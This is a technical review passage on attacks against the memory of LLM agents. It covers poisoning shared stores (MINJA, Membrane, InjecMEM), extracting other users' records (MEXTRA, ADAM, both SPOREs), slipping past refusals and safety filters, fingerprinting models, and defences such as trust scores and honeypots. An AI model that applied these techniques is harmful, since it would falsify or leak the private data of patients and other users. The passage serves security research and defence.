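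The published success rates therefore don't apply directly to the current product, but the new design could still help a false memory compete with a true one. A memory ranks higher if it mentions an entity in the user's question, and the open-source release keeps contradictory facts side by side. An attacker who named the right entity might benefit from both features without needing the correct relation label. It would take a new experiment to measure how often this works.

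### Two attackers on one defensive memory

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacker whose poison had to pass through a system's learning process with one who wrote directly to its memory. Membrane is a guard that decides whether a language model should receive a request. Each record in its memory describes an attack strategy and gives conditions for blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones that look similar.

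The guard learns from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. After each pair, a language model selects whether to create, update or delete a record or leave the memory unchanged, then writes any new content. Ordinary software rejects records that have the wrong format, nearly duplicate an existing record or exceed the limit of 200.

The first attacker controls the feedback that the guard learns from but can't see inside the system. Choi and colleagues call this attacker "black-box", but it has far more access than an ordinary user, who normally can't control a guard's feedback. They also suppressed the standard guard mechanism during the attack. The second attacker knows the record format and writes records directly into memory.

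Both attackers tried to make the guard allow harmful requests and, in separate tests, refuse harmless ones. Choi and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and used a language model to generate harmless counterparts.

| Attacker | Poisoning rate | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Works through the learning process | 10% | 2.1% | 10.8% |
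| Works through the learning process | 20% | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Writes directly | 10% | 1.2% | 22.1% |
| Writes directly | 20% | 2.1% | 32.1% |

Neither attacker made the guard noticeably more permissive. All the percentages in the table are consistent with a test of 240 requests, so the increase from 2.1% to 2.5% may be a single extra failure. The attacks were better at making the guard refuse harmless requests. At the 20% poisoning rate, refusals rose by 4.6 percentage points when the poison went through the learning process and by 21.3 points when the attacker wrote it directly.

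In the tests that aimed to cause refusals at the 20% rate, the retrieval rate for poisoned records was only slightly higher when the attacker wrote them directly (9.2%) than when they went through the learning process (7.5%). The learning process therefore probably made the malicious content less effective, as well as slightly harder to retrieve.

This is evidence that hidden processing can weaken poison, but Membrane is unusually hard to mislead. Before the guard sees any records, a language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and it removed 33–44% of the poisoned records that the system retrieved. The guard treats the remaining records as advice and can decide against them. Its underlying model can already recognize many dangerous requests, so a false record has to override that judgment.

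The other systems use memory differently. EHRAgent retrieves past code as an example to imitate, and the agents in the ShadowMerge tests used relations as evidence for the fact in question. A model may have no independent way to check which patient number a hospital now uses, or how a company wants its employees to handle files. Membrane's resistance to poisoning is therefore weak evidence of how well these memories would resist it.

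Choi and colleagues also tested defending against direct writes by giving unverified records a tenth of the normal weight in the retrieval ranking. The poisoned records stopped appearing, and refusals at the 20% rate returned to 10.8%. But records that go through the learning process keep their full weight, so this defence wouldn't stop the first attacker.

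## Getting a stored record retrieved without seeing the retriever

A malicious record in a shared store is harmless until the agent retrieves it for somebody else. An agent like EHRAgent puts only a few records into its prompt, so the attacker's record has to rank among the top k for the victim's question. The attacker doesn't write that question and never sees the ranking.

### What the attacker can guess and what stays hidden

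A named entity is the easiest part of a user's query to guess. In a MINJA attack, anyone who asks about the targeted patient will probably type the patient's number. The attacker can also guess the topic, because clinicians often ask about drugs, test results and costs. Dong and colleagues recommend varied attack queries about the same patient, so that at least one resembles whatever the user asks.

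An attack is much more likely to succeed if the attacker correctly guesses the topic of the later query. Pulipaka and colleagues tested false memories meant to change an assistant's behaviour, in a setting where the attacker plants text in documents. The end-to-end success rate was between 41.0% and 73.9%, depending on the model, when the later query was closely related to the attacker's goal, and at most 1.0% when it was distantly related.

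The typical wording of victims' queries is harder to predict. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) reran MINJA on hospital records as a baseline for their own attack. MINJA succeeded for 56.7% of victim queries worded much like a template question, and for 33.3% of those that asked for the same thing in the least similar words.

The similarity scores, the value of k and the competing records all stay hidden. Let s_k(q*) be the k-th highest similarity score among the genuine records for the victim's query q*. Leaving ties aside, the agent retrieves at least one malicious record p if:

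the highest f(q*, p) among the malicious records > s_k(q*)

The attacker's wording affects only the left side. On the right side, if s_k changes at all, it rises as genuine records are added and falls as k increases. If the store has fewer than k genuine records, there is no s_k, and the agent retrieves a malicious record however little it resembles the question, unless the agent also requires a minimum score.

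### An example with three places

Suppose a clinician asks an agent which drugs patient 1042 received last month, and the agent retrieves three stored records. An attacker has already stored a similar question whose answer contains another patient's data. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Stored question | Similarity to the clinician's question | Rank in a nearly empty store | Rank after four correct records arrive |
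|---|---|---|---|
| Which drugs did patient 1042 receive this month? | 0.94 | Not yet stored | 1 |
| Which drugs did patient 1042 receive last year? | 0.91 | Not yet stored | 2 |
| List patient 1042's drugs for last month | 0.88 | Not yet stored | 3 |
| **What was patient 1042 given in March? (malicious)** | **0.84** | **1** | **4** |
| What did patient 1042's drugs cost? | 0.79 | Not yet stored | 5 |
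| When did patient 2210 last have an X-ray? | 0.45 | 2 | 6 |
| How many beds are free on ward 6? | 0.31 | 3 | 7 |

The malicious record initially ranks first, and the other two examples contain nothing that would correct it. After colleagues ask four ordinary questions about the same patient, the record drops to fourth and the agent leaves it out. Its score is still 0.84, but it now needs more than 0.88 to be included.

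If the agent retrieved four records, it would get the malicious one and three correct examples about the same patient. If the clinician had asked what patient 1042 "was given" last month, the malicious record might have ranked first again. The attacker can't see how the clinician words the question, how many records the agent retrieves, or how the malicious record ranks against the others.

### MINJA when more people use the agent

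Dong and colleagues tested this kind of competition by varying the number of harmless queries from other users while keeping the number of attack queries the same. They averaged the results over three pairs of victim and target terms.

| End-to-end success rate | 25 harmless queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
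| RAP, WebShop | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than half on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on the other two datasets. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are typically short and have a similar structure for every patient, which makes the malicious records harder to retrieve.

The harmless queries had nothing to do with the victim term, so the competition came from questions about other patients. Two identically worded questions about different patients can have more similar embeddings than two different questions about the same patient, because a patient number carries little meaning. The eICU and WebShop attacks targeted drugs and products, whose names carry more meaning. This may be another reason the extra queries protected those victims less.

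The experiment didn't measure retrieval directly. On MIMIC-III, the injection success rate also fell from 100% to 82.2%, so the attacker had fewer malicious records in the store. But that drop is too small to explain why the end-to-end rate more than halved.

Even the fullest store was small. If the attacker sent 75 messages, as in the main experiment, they wrote about 42% of the store's records. In a real hospital, some of the genuine records would also be about the victim.

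### Stores with thousands of records

Chen, Gao and colleagues ran MINJA against much larger stores, using GPT-5.4-mini as the agent's model. They sent 90 attack messages for each pair on MIMIC-III and 30 on the other datasets.

| Agent and dataset | Genuine records | MINJA's end-to-end success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 5,842 | 60.1% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 5,842 | 66.3% |
| RAP, WebShop | 2,000 | 8.9% |
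| Data Interpreter, choosing AI models for software | 2,000 | 29.6% |

The WebShop result isn't purely a failure of retrieval, because only 32.2% of attack queries produced the intended record in the first place.

On MIMIC-III, MINJA surprisingly did about twice as well against 5,842 genuine records as it had against 100 harmless queries in the original test. The embedding model probably explains much of the difference. Dong and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for EHRAgent, while Chen, Gao and colleagues mainly used e5-small-v2. When Chen, Gao and colleagues switched to MiniLM for three of their pairs, MINJA succeeded for only 6.8%, 12.6% and 18.4% of victim queries.

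They also compared four embedding models on one pair. The agent retrieved at least one malicious record for 75.7% of victim queries with e5-small-v2, but for 30.1% with MiniLM. The other two models fell in between. Dong and colleagues had found that MINJA performed stably with six embedding models, but their store held far fewer genuine records. In a large store, an attacker's chances may depend heavily on the embedding model, which they can't see.

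These large stores also lacked the records most likely to outrank a malicious one, which are correct answers about the victim. Chen, Gao and colleagues removed every record about the MIMIC-III patients under attack and left thousands of others in the store. In the example above, correct records about the victim pushed the malicious one out of the top three.

*MemPoison* also tests MINJA against a store that held 2,000 genuine records and kept text unchanged. The store accepted the malicious record every time, but the record ranked first for only 45% of the test queries in a personal assistant, 36% in a financial agent and 6% in a medical one. *MemPoison* attributes the low rates to overlap between the embeddings of malicious and genuine records.

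The same overlap made the agents retrieve MINJA's record for unrelated questions. The personal assistant's accuracy on harmless questions fell from 93% to 46%, a drop its operator would probably notice.

Stored text is also harder to retrieve when the memory system rewrites it first. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* examines four attacks that plant text in outside material. The average retrieval success rate was 93.1% when the original text went straight into memory and 77.9% after the memory systems had processed it. Changing the text to make it easier to retrieve also made the system less likely to store the harmful part, lowering the write success rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. An account holder whose messages go through similar processing would face the same trade-off.

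### What the retriever compares

Chen, Gao and colleagues also tried MINJA with several retrieval methods on MIMIC-III. The percentages below are the share of victim queries for which at least one malicious record reached the top four.

| Retrieval method | Retrieval success rate |
|---|---|
| Edit distance | 3.8% |
| Keyword matching | 20.7% |
| Keywords and embeddings combined | 50.6% |
| Embeddings | 75.1% |
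| Embeddings combined with matching of named entities | 94.4% |
| Only records that name the patient, ranked by embeddings | 100% |

The last row shows 100% because the test included no genuine records about these patients, so a search limited to records naming them could find only the attacker's. In a real hospital, the same search would also find the patient's genuine records, which might well be retrieved instead of the attacker's.

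Edit distance almost stopped the attack. Chen, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the false text that MINJA adds to its questions. If an attacker adds text r to the end of a question q, the edit distance between the two versions is the length of r:

lev(q, q + r) = |r|

The distance between q and a genuine question g can't exceed the length of the longer one:

lev(q, g) ≤ max(|q|, |g|)

Suppose the added text is 160 characters long, and the victim's question and a genuine stored question are 70 characters each. The genuine question is at most 70 edits from the victim's, while the attacker's version is 160 edits away even if it begins with exactly the same words. The genuine question therefore ranks higher, whatever it is about.

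MINJA's last message has no added text, so this can't be the whole explanation. Edit distance also depends little on which patient a question is about. A question with the victim's exact wording but a different five-digit patient number is at most five edits away, while a malicious question about the right patient in different words may be dozens away.

Added text also weakens an attack when the retriever uses embeddings, though less. In a test on one pair, the agent retrieved a malicious record for 33.0% of victim queries when the attacker's questions included MINJA's full false text, and for 57.3% when they included a shortened version.

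### An attack on a store with six genuine records

In a study published in January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested a version of MINJA on an agent that used edit distance to retrieve three records. The attacker asked how long a certain patient had last stayed in intensive care and added false text to the question. The attacker then sent the same question with less of the false text, and the researchers later asked it with none.

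They first ran the attack with an empty memory, then with six genuine records. Four were general health questions, and two were about the victim patient but asked for other information.

| Model | Memory before the attack | Reported injection success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six genuine records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
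| Llama-3.1-8B | Six genuine records | 99.95% | 0% |

When memory began empty, the attacker's two records were the only ones available, so the agent was bound to retrieve both. With six genuine records there were eight candidates for three places. Choosing three at random would include at least one malicious record 64% of the time:

1 − (6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6) ≈ 0.64

The reported figure for GPT-4o-mini was 26.67%, so the malicious records did worse than chance. Sunil and colleagues explain that the victim's question doesn't mention the target patient, so genuine questions that name only the victim are closer to it than the malicious records are.

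Sunil and colleagues seem to use "injection rate" for two different things, which is why the two models' rates look contradictory. For GPT-4o-mini, they describe malicious records being selected for the prompt, which is retrieval success. For Llama-3.1-8B, they describe the agent accepting malicious records into memory. Genuine records don't stop an agent from storing new ones, so the Llama rate could stay near 100% even if the attack failed completely.

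Sunil and colleagues think Llama-3.1-8B followed the correct examples instead of the malicious ones. Without a separate retrieval rate, we can't tell how often a malicious record reached the prompt but had no effect, and how often it never reached the prompt. They also mention correct records that accumulated during the tests, so Llama's memory may have held more than the original six.

### More malicious messages or more retrieved records

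Sunil and colleagues expected that four malicious messages would work better than two, but the difference was negligible. All four contained false text, so they probably had the same disadvantage under edit distance. Retrieving more records helped the attacker much more:

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini, reported injection success | GPT-4o-mini, end-to-end success | Llama-3.1-8B, end-to-end success |
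|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 100% | 38% | 27.27% |

In these tests, memory held six genuine records and four malicious ones, so an agent that retrieved ten records retrieved them all. Yet the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 38% of cases, compared with 62% when memory began empty. Genuine records can therefore protect the victim both by keeping malicious records out of the prompt and by weakening the influence of those that get in.

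*MemPoison* describes a similar pattern in a test with five malicious records. As the agent retrieved more records, it became almost certain to include a malicious one, but the success of simpler attacks peaked at about five retrieved records and then fell, because every additional record was genuine. Retrieving more records therefore makes it easier for an attacker to get a malicious one retrieved, but may also add enough correct examples to outweigh the malicious ones.

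### How far the results apply

Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and two small models. Their attack was weaker than the original MINJA in that no malicious record had a clean question, but their test was easier for the attacker because the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had used.

It is hard to tell how many tests the percentages are based on. With 50 versions of the false text, each failure should change a rate by two percentage points, so a rate of 99.95% is impossible. Rates of 6.67% and 26.67% would fit 15, 30 or 45 tests, but not 50. The large fall in attack success is still informative, though the exact figures may not be.

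One of the two supposedly successful records about the victim also has a placeholder where the lab test's code number should be, so the record's code wouldn't work as printed. The retriever compares only questions, so even a faulty genuine record can be retrieved in place of a malicious one.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that an attack would be very difficult in a real healthcare system with millions of records. Their results support this for agents that retrieve records by edit distance, as the original EHRAgent does. But MINJA's 60.1% success rate against 5,842 records shows that the size of the store alone isn't enough to protect an agent that uses embeddings. Correct records that resemble the victim's question protect it more, but the store may have none if nobody has asked a similar question before.

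### Using trust as well as similarity

An operator can also stop ranking records by similarity alone. Sunil and colleagues do this with the same trust score they use to decide whether a record enters memory.

A record's trust score falls as the record gets older, and the agent ignores records whose score drops below a threshold. It ranks the rest by a combination of trust and similarity to the question, so a malicious record could match the victim's question perfectly and still rank below a more trusted one.

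This works only if malicious records get lower scores than genuine ones. In the Gemini 2.0 Flash test described earlier, many malicious records got the same perfect score as genuine ones.

Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold more carefully, but their data suggest that this wouldn't solve the problem. With GPT-4o-mini, no record scored above 0.4. With Gemini, every rejected record scored 0.4 or less and every accepted one scored exactly 1.0. Any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would therefore have led to the same decisions in both runs. It is unclear how a threshold low enough for GPT-4o-mini to store anything would keep malicious records out.

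It's also unclear how many of the 23 records rejected by the GPT-4o-mini gate were malicious. The researchers identify only two of the 101 malicious queries as blocked by the gate, and suggest that an earlier screening of messages and answers stopped many of the others. If most of the rejected records were harmless, the gate was discarding records that could have competed with an attacker's.

The Gemini gate may have accepted more than the 54 malicious records counted. The researchers identified those by the false instructions in their questions, but the record most useful to a MINJA attacker has an ordinary question and a corrupt answer. Some of the other 28 accepted records could be of this kind, because they came from follow-up questions about the victims. The score compares each record's answer with the known correct answer, which should catch such records, but only where the correct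 answer is available.

Lowering a record's trust as it ages also gives limited protection. In a simulation of retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, the system would have kept all 82 records that Gemini had accepted. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can act at any time, including just before the victim asks a question, when a malicious record would have lost almost no trust. The older genuine records competing with it would have lost more.

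Sunil and colleagues planned to measure how often attacks succeeded with the defences on and how accurately the agent answered ordinary questions, but they report neither result. Their study therefore shows how the gate scored records, but not whether it protected users.

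## What the agent's answers reveal about its memory

An account holder can't see the store, the write gate or the ranking, but can read the agent's replies. For an attacker trying to plant a record, those replies are the only evidence of whether the attack is working. They can also disclose other users' records. An agent with a shared store retrieves k records and adds them to the prompt before it answers, so the model may copy other users' questions into its reply.

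An agent can leak data from its memory, from document collections or from the data behind a tool. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) separates memory extraction, which targets past interactions and stored facts, from attacks on the other two. The attacker has more control over what is retrieved from memory in an agent like EHRAgent, which compares the user's own question with the stored ones, than over a database search through a tool. For that search, the agent first chooses the tool and writes the search terms, and either step can divert the attacker's request.

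In a team of agents, the records may belong to an agent that the attacker never talks to. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures memory leakage in such teams. It recommends giving agents few connections to one another and keeping potential attackers as far as possible from sensitive records.

### Answers, actions and token probabilities

Products differ in how much of the agent's work they show to users.

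| What the attacker sees | What it can reveal | Does an ordinary account show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Text copied from stored records, or a changed answer that suggests the agent retrieved a malicious one | Yes |
| Reasoning or actions | Whether the agent followed a planted record, and any stored text in its code or searches | Depends on the product |
| Token probabilities | Words or digits that the model considered likely but didn't write | Usually not |

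The second level matters for poisoning as well as for reading records. Suppose a MINJA attacker asks about patient v and gets a list of drugs. Unless they know what v or the target patient t takes, they can't tell whose list it is, but if they saw code that looks up t's number, they would know the list was t's. The attacker approves answers that contain the false link, and these are much easier to identify if the agent shows its reasoning.

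The third level exists because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some programming interfaces return the most likely alternatives along with the text. The hospital's software might receive these from the company that runs the model, but a clinician typing into a chat window normally wouldn't see them.

### MEXTRA: asking for other people's questions

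*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, first released in February 2025, introduced MEXTRA (memory extraction attack). The attack targeted EHRAgent and the shopping agent RAP, both running on GPT-4o. The attacker wants the questions other people have asked the agent, which might name a patient or reveal what someone was trying to buy.

Each request has two parts. The first identifies earlier users' questions as the target, because the prompt also contains other material, such as table descriptions and tool definitions. The second asks the agent to return those questions in its usual output format.

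The second part is necessary because many agents don't simply reply in prose. EHRAgent writes code and returns the result of running it, so the attacker asks it to return the stored questions as that result. RAP operates a shopping website by searching and clicking, so the attacker asks it to enter the questions as search text. With RAP, the attacker has to see the agent's actions as well as its final answer.

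The study considers two levels of attacker knowledge. At the basic level, the attacker knows what the agent is for and what tasks it performs, as any user would. At the advanced level, the attacker has also worked out how the agent compares questions. In both cases, a language model writes many versions of the attacker's request. The advanced attacker can tell the model to vary their length if the agent uses edit distance, or their subject matter if it uses cosine similarity.

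The researchers sent 30 requests to each agent, with 200 records in memory:

| | EHRAgent | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | Edit distance | Cosine similarity |
| Records retrieved per request | 4 | 3 |
| Most that 30 requests could expose | 120 | 90 |
| Different stored questions extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Share of the store | 25% | 13% |

The maximum follows from how the agent builds its prompt. The model receives only k records at a time, so it can't copy any others, however cleverly the attacker words the request. For n requests to a store of size |M|:

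different records exposed ≤ min(|M|, n × k)

The attack fell well short of this maximum, mainly because different requests retrieved the same records. Refusals were a smaller problem, since up to 87% of requests exposed every question the agent had retrieved.

When each request exposes at most four records (k = 4), an attacker needs at least 50 requests to read a store of 200 records and at least 1,461 to read one of 5,842, the size of the hospital store in Chen, Gao and colleagues' tests. Limiting messages per account would therefore slow the attack considerably in a large store, though even one leaked question could seriously breach a patient's privacy.

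The fixed store probably helped the attacker. An agent that saves every interaction would also save the attacker's requests, and because these closely resemble one another, it might retrieve them instead of other users' questions. Unlike the researchers, an attacker also can't compare an extracted question with the store to check whether the model made it up.

### Why edit distance leaks more

The agents leaked more records when they retrieved them by edit distance than by cosine similarity. The attacker's requests all mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings are similar and tend to retrieve the same records. Edit distance depends on length and spelling, which the attacker can change without changing what the request means.

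The effect of length follows from the definition. Turning a request p into a stored question g takes at least as many edits as the difference between their lengths:

lev(p, g) ≥ | |p| − |g| |

If a request p is so long that it contains all the characters of a stored question g in the right order, the distance between them is exactly |p| − |g|, so the longest stored questions are the closest. Shorter requests tend to be closest to shorter questions, so an attacker can reach different parts of the store by varying the request's length.

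Retrieving records by edit distance almost stopped MINJA in Chen, Gao and colleagues' tests, but it makes the genuine records easier to read. An operator who chose a retriever only for its resistance to poisoning might therefore make the agent's memory less private.

Gao and colleagues found another reason why different requests to an embedding-based retriever return overlapping records. Many extraction attacks combine a topic with a fixed instruction to reveal whatever the agent retrieves. Topics as different as health and finance should retrieve different records, but adding the same instruction to both makes their embeddings more similar, so the attacker keeps getting records they have already seen.

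### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

MEXTRA's requests vary, but the attacker doesn't have to use one answer to write the next request. Two attacks on document collections do use earlier answers this way. RAG-Thief takes a passage it has already extracted, generates text that might come before or after it, and uses that text to search for neighbouring passages. IKEA, by Wang, Qu and colleagues, asks harmless-looking questions and changes their topics in response to earlier answers.

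In *ADAM*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to agent memory. Their attack estimates what kinds of data the memory contains and uses entropy to choose further queries. Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible results of a query have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An attacker generally learns more from a query when they can't predict the result. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and is 0 bits when the result is certain and 2 bits when four results are equally likely. For example, someone who had already extracted many questions about drugs from a hospital agent might learn more by asking about scans.

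The 100% success rate that Lyu and colleagues report is their best result, not their average. Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, a third-party collection of results, shows ADAM ahead of MEXTRA on all four models listed: GPT-4, Qwen2-72B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well ADAM would work on current models. Adaptive queries can reduce repetition, but they still can't expose more than k records at a time.

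An attack that uses earlier answers can still stop finding new records. Gao and colleagues compared RAG-Thief, IKEA and MEXTRA with a new method that searches regions of the embedding space it hasn't covered. All four kept the instruction to reveal records separate from the search text. The three older methods found few new records after about 100 queries, while the new one had extracted nearly twice as many records by 200. These tests used a malicious tool, but an account holder also has to find records they haven't already seen.

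### How reading memory could help an attacker plant records

An attacker who reads part of a shared store can learn how its users word their questions, which would help the attacker write a malicious record that resembles a future victim's query. If the agent reveals four genuine records at once, the attacker knows that k, the number of records retrieved per query, is at least four. The attacker might also find their own record, which would confirm that the agent stored it.

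The agent's answers give the attacker an incomplete and somewhat distorted view of its memory. The attacker's instruction to reveal records changes the query's embedding, so the agent may retrieve different records than it would for the victim's plain question.

If each user's memory is isolated, an attacker could still learn from their own records how a system like Mem0 rewrites a message before storing it, but not what other users have stored.

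### Spore: text alone or text with probabilities

MEXTRA has to bring a record into the prompt and then get the model to reveal it. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, April 2026) studies only the second step. Its attack starts with private information already in the model's context. The tests don't include a shared store or a retriever, so the success rates apply only when the secret is already in the prompt.

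Spore gets the model to write a slightly altered version of the secret, which looks less like a disclosure, and the attacker then reverses the alteration. The request also makes the information seem less sensitive than it is.

Suppose the secret is 4821 and the model adds 2 to one digit, giving 4841. An attacker who sees only the text doesn't know which digit changed, so the original could be 2841, 4641 or 4821. An attacker who also sees token probabilities can tell which other digits were likely at each position. If 2 appears as an alternative to the 4 in the third position, they may recover 4821 without guessing.

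Cui and colleagues tested Spore on 560 privacy-related examples from a public dataset, which included information such as bank account numbers, phone numbers and addresses. They also ran a version of MEXTRA's requests on the same examples. The percentages below are for attackers who saw only text.

| Model | MEXTRA, one attempt | MEXTRA, five attempts | Spore, one attempt | Spore, five attempts |
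|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6% | 53.8% | 69.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | 5.0% | 60.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.4% | 1.1% | 22.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3.4% | 11.8% | 35.0% | 62.9% |

MEXTRA's original results with GPT-4o don't hold for all newer models. MEXTRA's requests failed completely on Claude Opus 4.6 but succeeded on GPT-5.4 in more than half of cases within five attempts. Spore's results show that a model can refuse a direct request and still reveal the same information in another form.

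Access to probabilities made surprisingly little difference to these rates. With GPT-5.4, Spore succeeded in 73.4% of cases in one attempt and 91.3% in five when it used probabilities, compared with 69.5% and 93.9% when it used text alone. With GPT-5.4-mini, the version that used probabilities did worse than the text-only version, at 44.8% and 69.3%.

Success means different things in the two versions of the attack. The text-only attacker succeeds if the secret is among at most 20 candidates, and needs 5.45 guesses on average to find it. The version with probabilities is designed to recover the secret in one pass. The difference could matter if a bank blocks an account after three wrong guesses, but it matters much less for a home address that the attacker can check elsewhere.

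Cui and colleagues also estimate how many queries an attack needs. If a reply B reveals I(B; T) bits of information about a secret T, and the attacker accepts an error rate of ε, then:

number of queries ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(B; T)

When more of the model's output is shown, each query can reveal more information, so fewer queries are needed. For an error rate of 1%, the bound is about seven queries at 1 bit each, or five at 1.5 bits. Cui and colleagues treat 1.5 bits as a rough upper limit, but this seems far too low for their own task. A random nine-digit number contains about 30 bits, and a list of 20 candidates leaves about 4.3 bits of uncertainty, so one successful reply must have revealed more than 25 bits.

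Spore was also harder to detect than MEXTRA. A safety model gave MEXTRA's requests an average risk rating of 94%, compared with 11% for Spore's. Adding a defence that tells the model to ignore malicious instructions reduced the text-only version's single-attempt success rate from 35.0% to 3.2% on Qwen3.6-Plus, but only from 69.5% to 66.3% on GPT-5.4.

### Detecting extraction across many questions

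A filter may detect nothing wrong with a single harmless-looking question, but an attacker who wants much of a large memory store has to ask many. *MemPot* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that uses this pattern. It assumes that attackers have the same access as normal users and don't know about the defence.

Wang and colleagues design decoy records, which they call honeypots, to turn up often in attackers' searches but rarely in ordinary users'. The operator adds these records to the agent's memory. Their text is harmless, so an ordinary user who retrieves one shouldn't be misled.

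After each query, the system compares the number of decoys retrieved with the number of genuine records. In the simplest version, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the ratio is:

r = decoys retrieved / genuine records retrieved

The system multiplies the ratios from successive queries and blocks its replies when the product reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the acceptable chance of blocking an ordinary user and β is the acceptable chance of missing an attacker. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the threshold is 90. If each of an attacker's queries retrieves three decoys and one genuine record, each ratio is 3. The product is 81 after four queries and 243 after five, so the system blocks the fifth reply.

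Wang and colleagues report a 50% improvement over the best existing methods on a standard measure of how well a detector separates attackers from ordinary users. But the defence needs examples of earlier attack queries, and a new attack might retrieve fewer decoys. An attacker might also mix in ordinary questions to keep the product low, or split the attack among several accounts.

This defence would probably do little against MINJA. A poisoning attacker asks repeatedly about one patient or product and doesn't need to search the rest of memory, so their queries might retrieve few decoys.

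### Reading isolated memory through a malicious tool

Gao and colleagues found that isolation prevents one user from extracting another's memories by asking questions. In July 2026, they published a different attack that can reach isolated memory because the attacker controls a tool that the victim's agent uses. They named it SPORE, but it's unrelated to Cui and colleagues' attack of the same name.

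Suppose a patient asks an assistant to book a medical appointment. The assistant retrieves the patient's health conditions from memory and may include them in its request to the booking service. If an attacker runs that service, they receive this information without needing to see the assistant's answer.

The attack makes this leak systematic. The tool first returns an instruction to send retrieved records back to it, and this instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory. The tool's later responses contain only search topics, which avoids the overlap that repeating the fixed instruction would cause. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool can also leave text in memory that restarts the process in a later conversation.

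Gao and colleagues tested this on an assistant with 200 stored records, using GPT-5-mini:

| How often the victim used the malicious tool | Records extracted |
|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% |
| 20 times, with ordinary questions in the same sessions | 47.0% |
| Once, followed by 200 routine questions in new sessions | 76.5% |

The last result is higher than the second because text in long-term memory kept restarting the attack. The routine questions were also on the same topic as that text. When the questions were much less similar, the attack still extracted 42.0% of the records.

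The attacker may also have an ordinary account, which they use to fill their own agent's memory with test data and refine the attack. The tool, not the account, gives them access to the victim's records, because it can return text to another person's agent and receive data from it. An ordinary account allows neither, unless the platform also lets users publish tools for other people's agents.

Instructions not to send private data to tools cut the extraction rate in the first test from 80.0% to 32.5%, and a filter on the tool's responses cut it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues recommend limiting which records each tool can receive, after classifying them by sensitivity. The platform's software would enforce this limit, so the attacker couldn't remove it by persuading the model.

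## What the attacker knows from outside the account

Restricting an attacker to an ordinary account doesn't limit what they know from other sources. Two people with ordinary accounts on a hospital's agent can send the same messages, and each sees only the replies the agent sends them. One may be a nurse who knows a patient's number and how colleagues phrase their questions, while the other may know nothing about the hospital but have a copy of the agent's language model at home. A paper can therefore restrict its attacker to one account and still assume that the attacker knows a great deal.

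### How an ordinary user could learn more

| What the attacker knows | How they could learn it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Which model writes the answers | The provider names it, or the attacker compares its replies with those of known models | Related models can give similar replies |
| The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Downloading them, if the developer publishes them | Developers of closed models, such as GPT-5.5, keep the weights secret |
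| The memory software | Reading public documentation, or guessing that the operator uses a popular open-source system | The operator may have changed the settings |
| The embedding model | Guessing that the operator kept the software's default | The operator can choose another |
| The victim's likely question | Using public examples, working in the same field, or seeing earlier questions in the agent's replies | The exact wording is hard to predict |
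| A patient's identifier | Treating the patient, seeing their paperwork, or finding the number in a question that the agent reveals | Outsiders rarely have a lawful way to get it |

Hiding the model's name gives an operator limited protection. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) shows how to identify a service's model from ordinary conversation. The researchers ask the service a question in its own field and compare the reply with those of known models. They then have each known model continue the service's reply, and they ask a follow-up question. Among 27 candidates, the method ranked the right model first in 80.6% of tests and in the top three in 90.3%. The method they compared it with got about 48% right. However, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes inferring a model's lineage from its replies alone as still challenging.

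An attacker who correctly identifies the model that writes the replies still doesn't have its weights. They also may not know which model extracts facts, because a system like Mem0 may use a different one for that.

Identifiers such as patient numbers are harder to get than product or drug names, which anyone can look up. Dong and colleagues let the attacker choose the victim's patient number and took the numbers in their tests from a research dataset. In a real hospital, a MINJA attacker needs two valid numbers belonging to patients whose records differ in a way that could cause harm, and a member of staff could find these numbers easily.

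### InjecMEM: one message and full knowledge of the model

*InjecMEM*, published in August 2026, assumes an attacker who sends a single message and can't see inside the memory system, but has the weights of the language model that answers users. The researchers grant access to the weights to isolate weaknesses in the memory system and make the tests easier to reproduce.

The message has two parts. The first gets the record retrieved when someone asks about a chosen topic, such as health. It covers the topic broadly, so it overlaps with many different questions. MemoryOS's retrieval score combines keywords and embeddings, and this broad coverage helps with both. The attacker can write this part without knowing in detail how either works.

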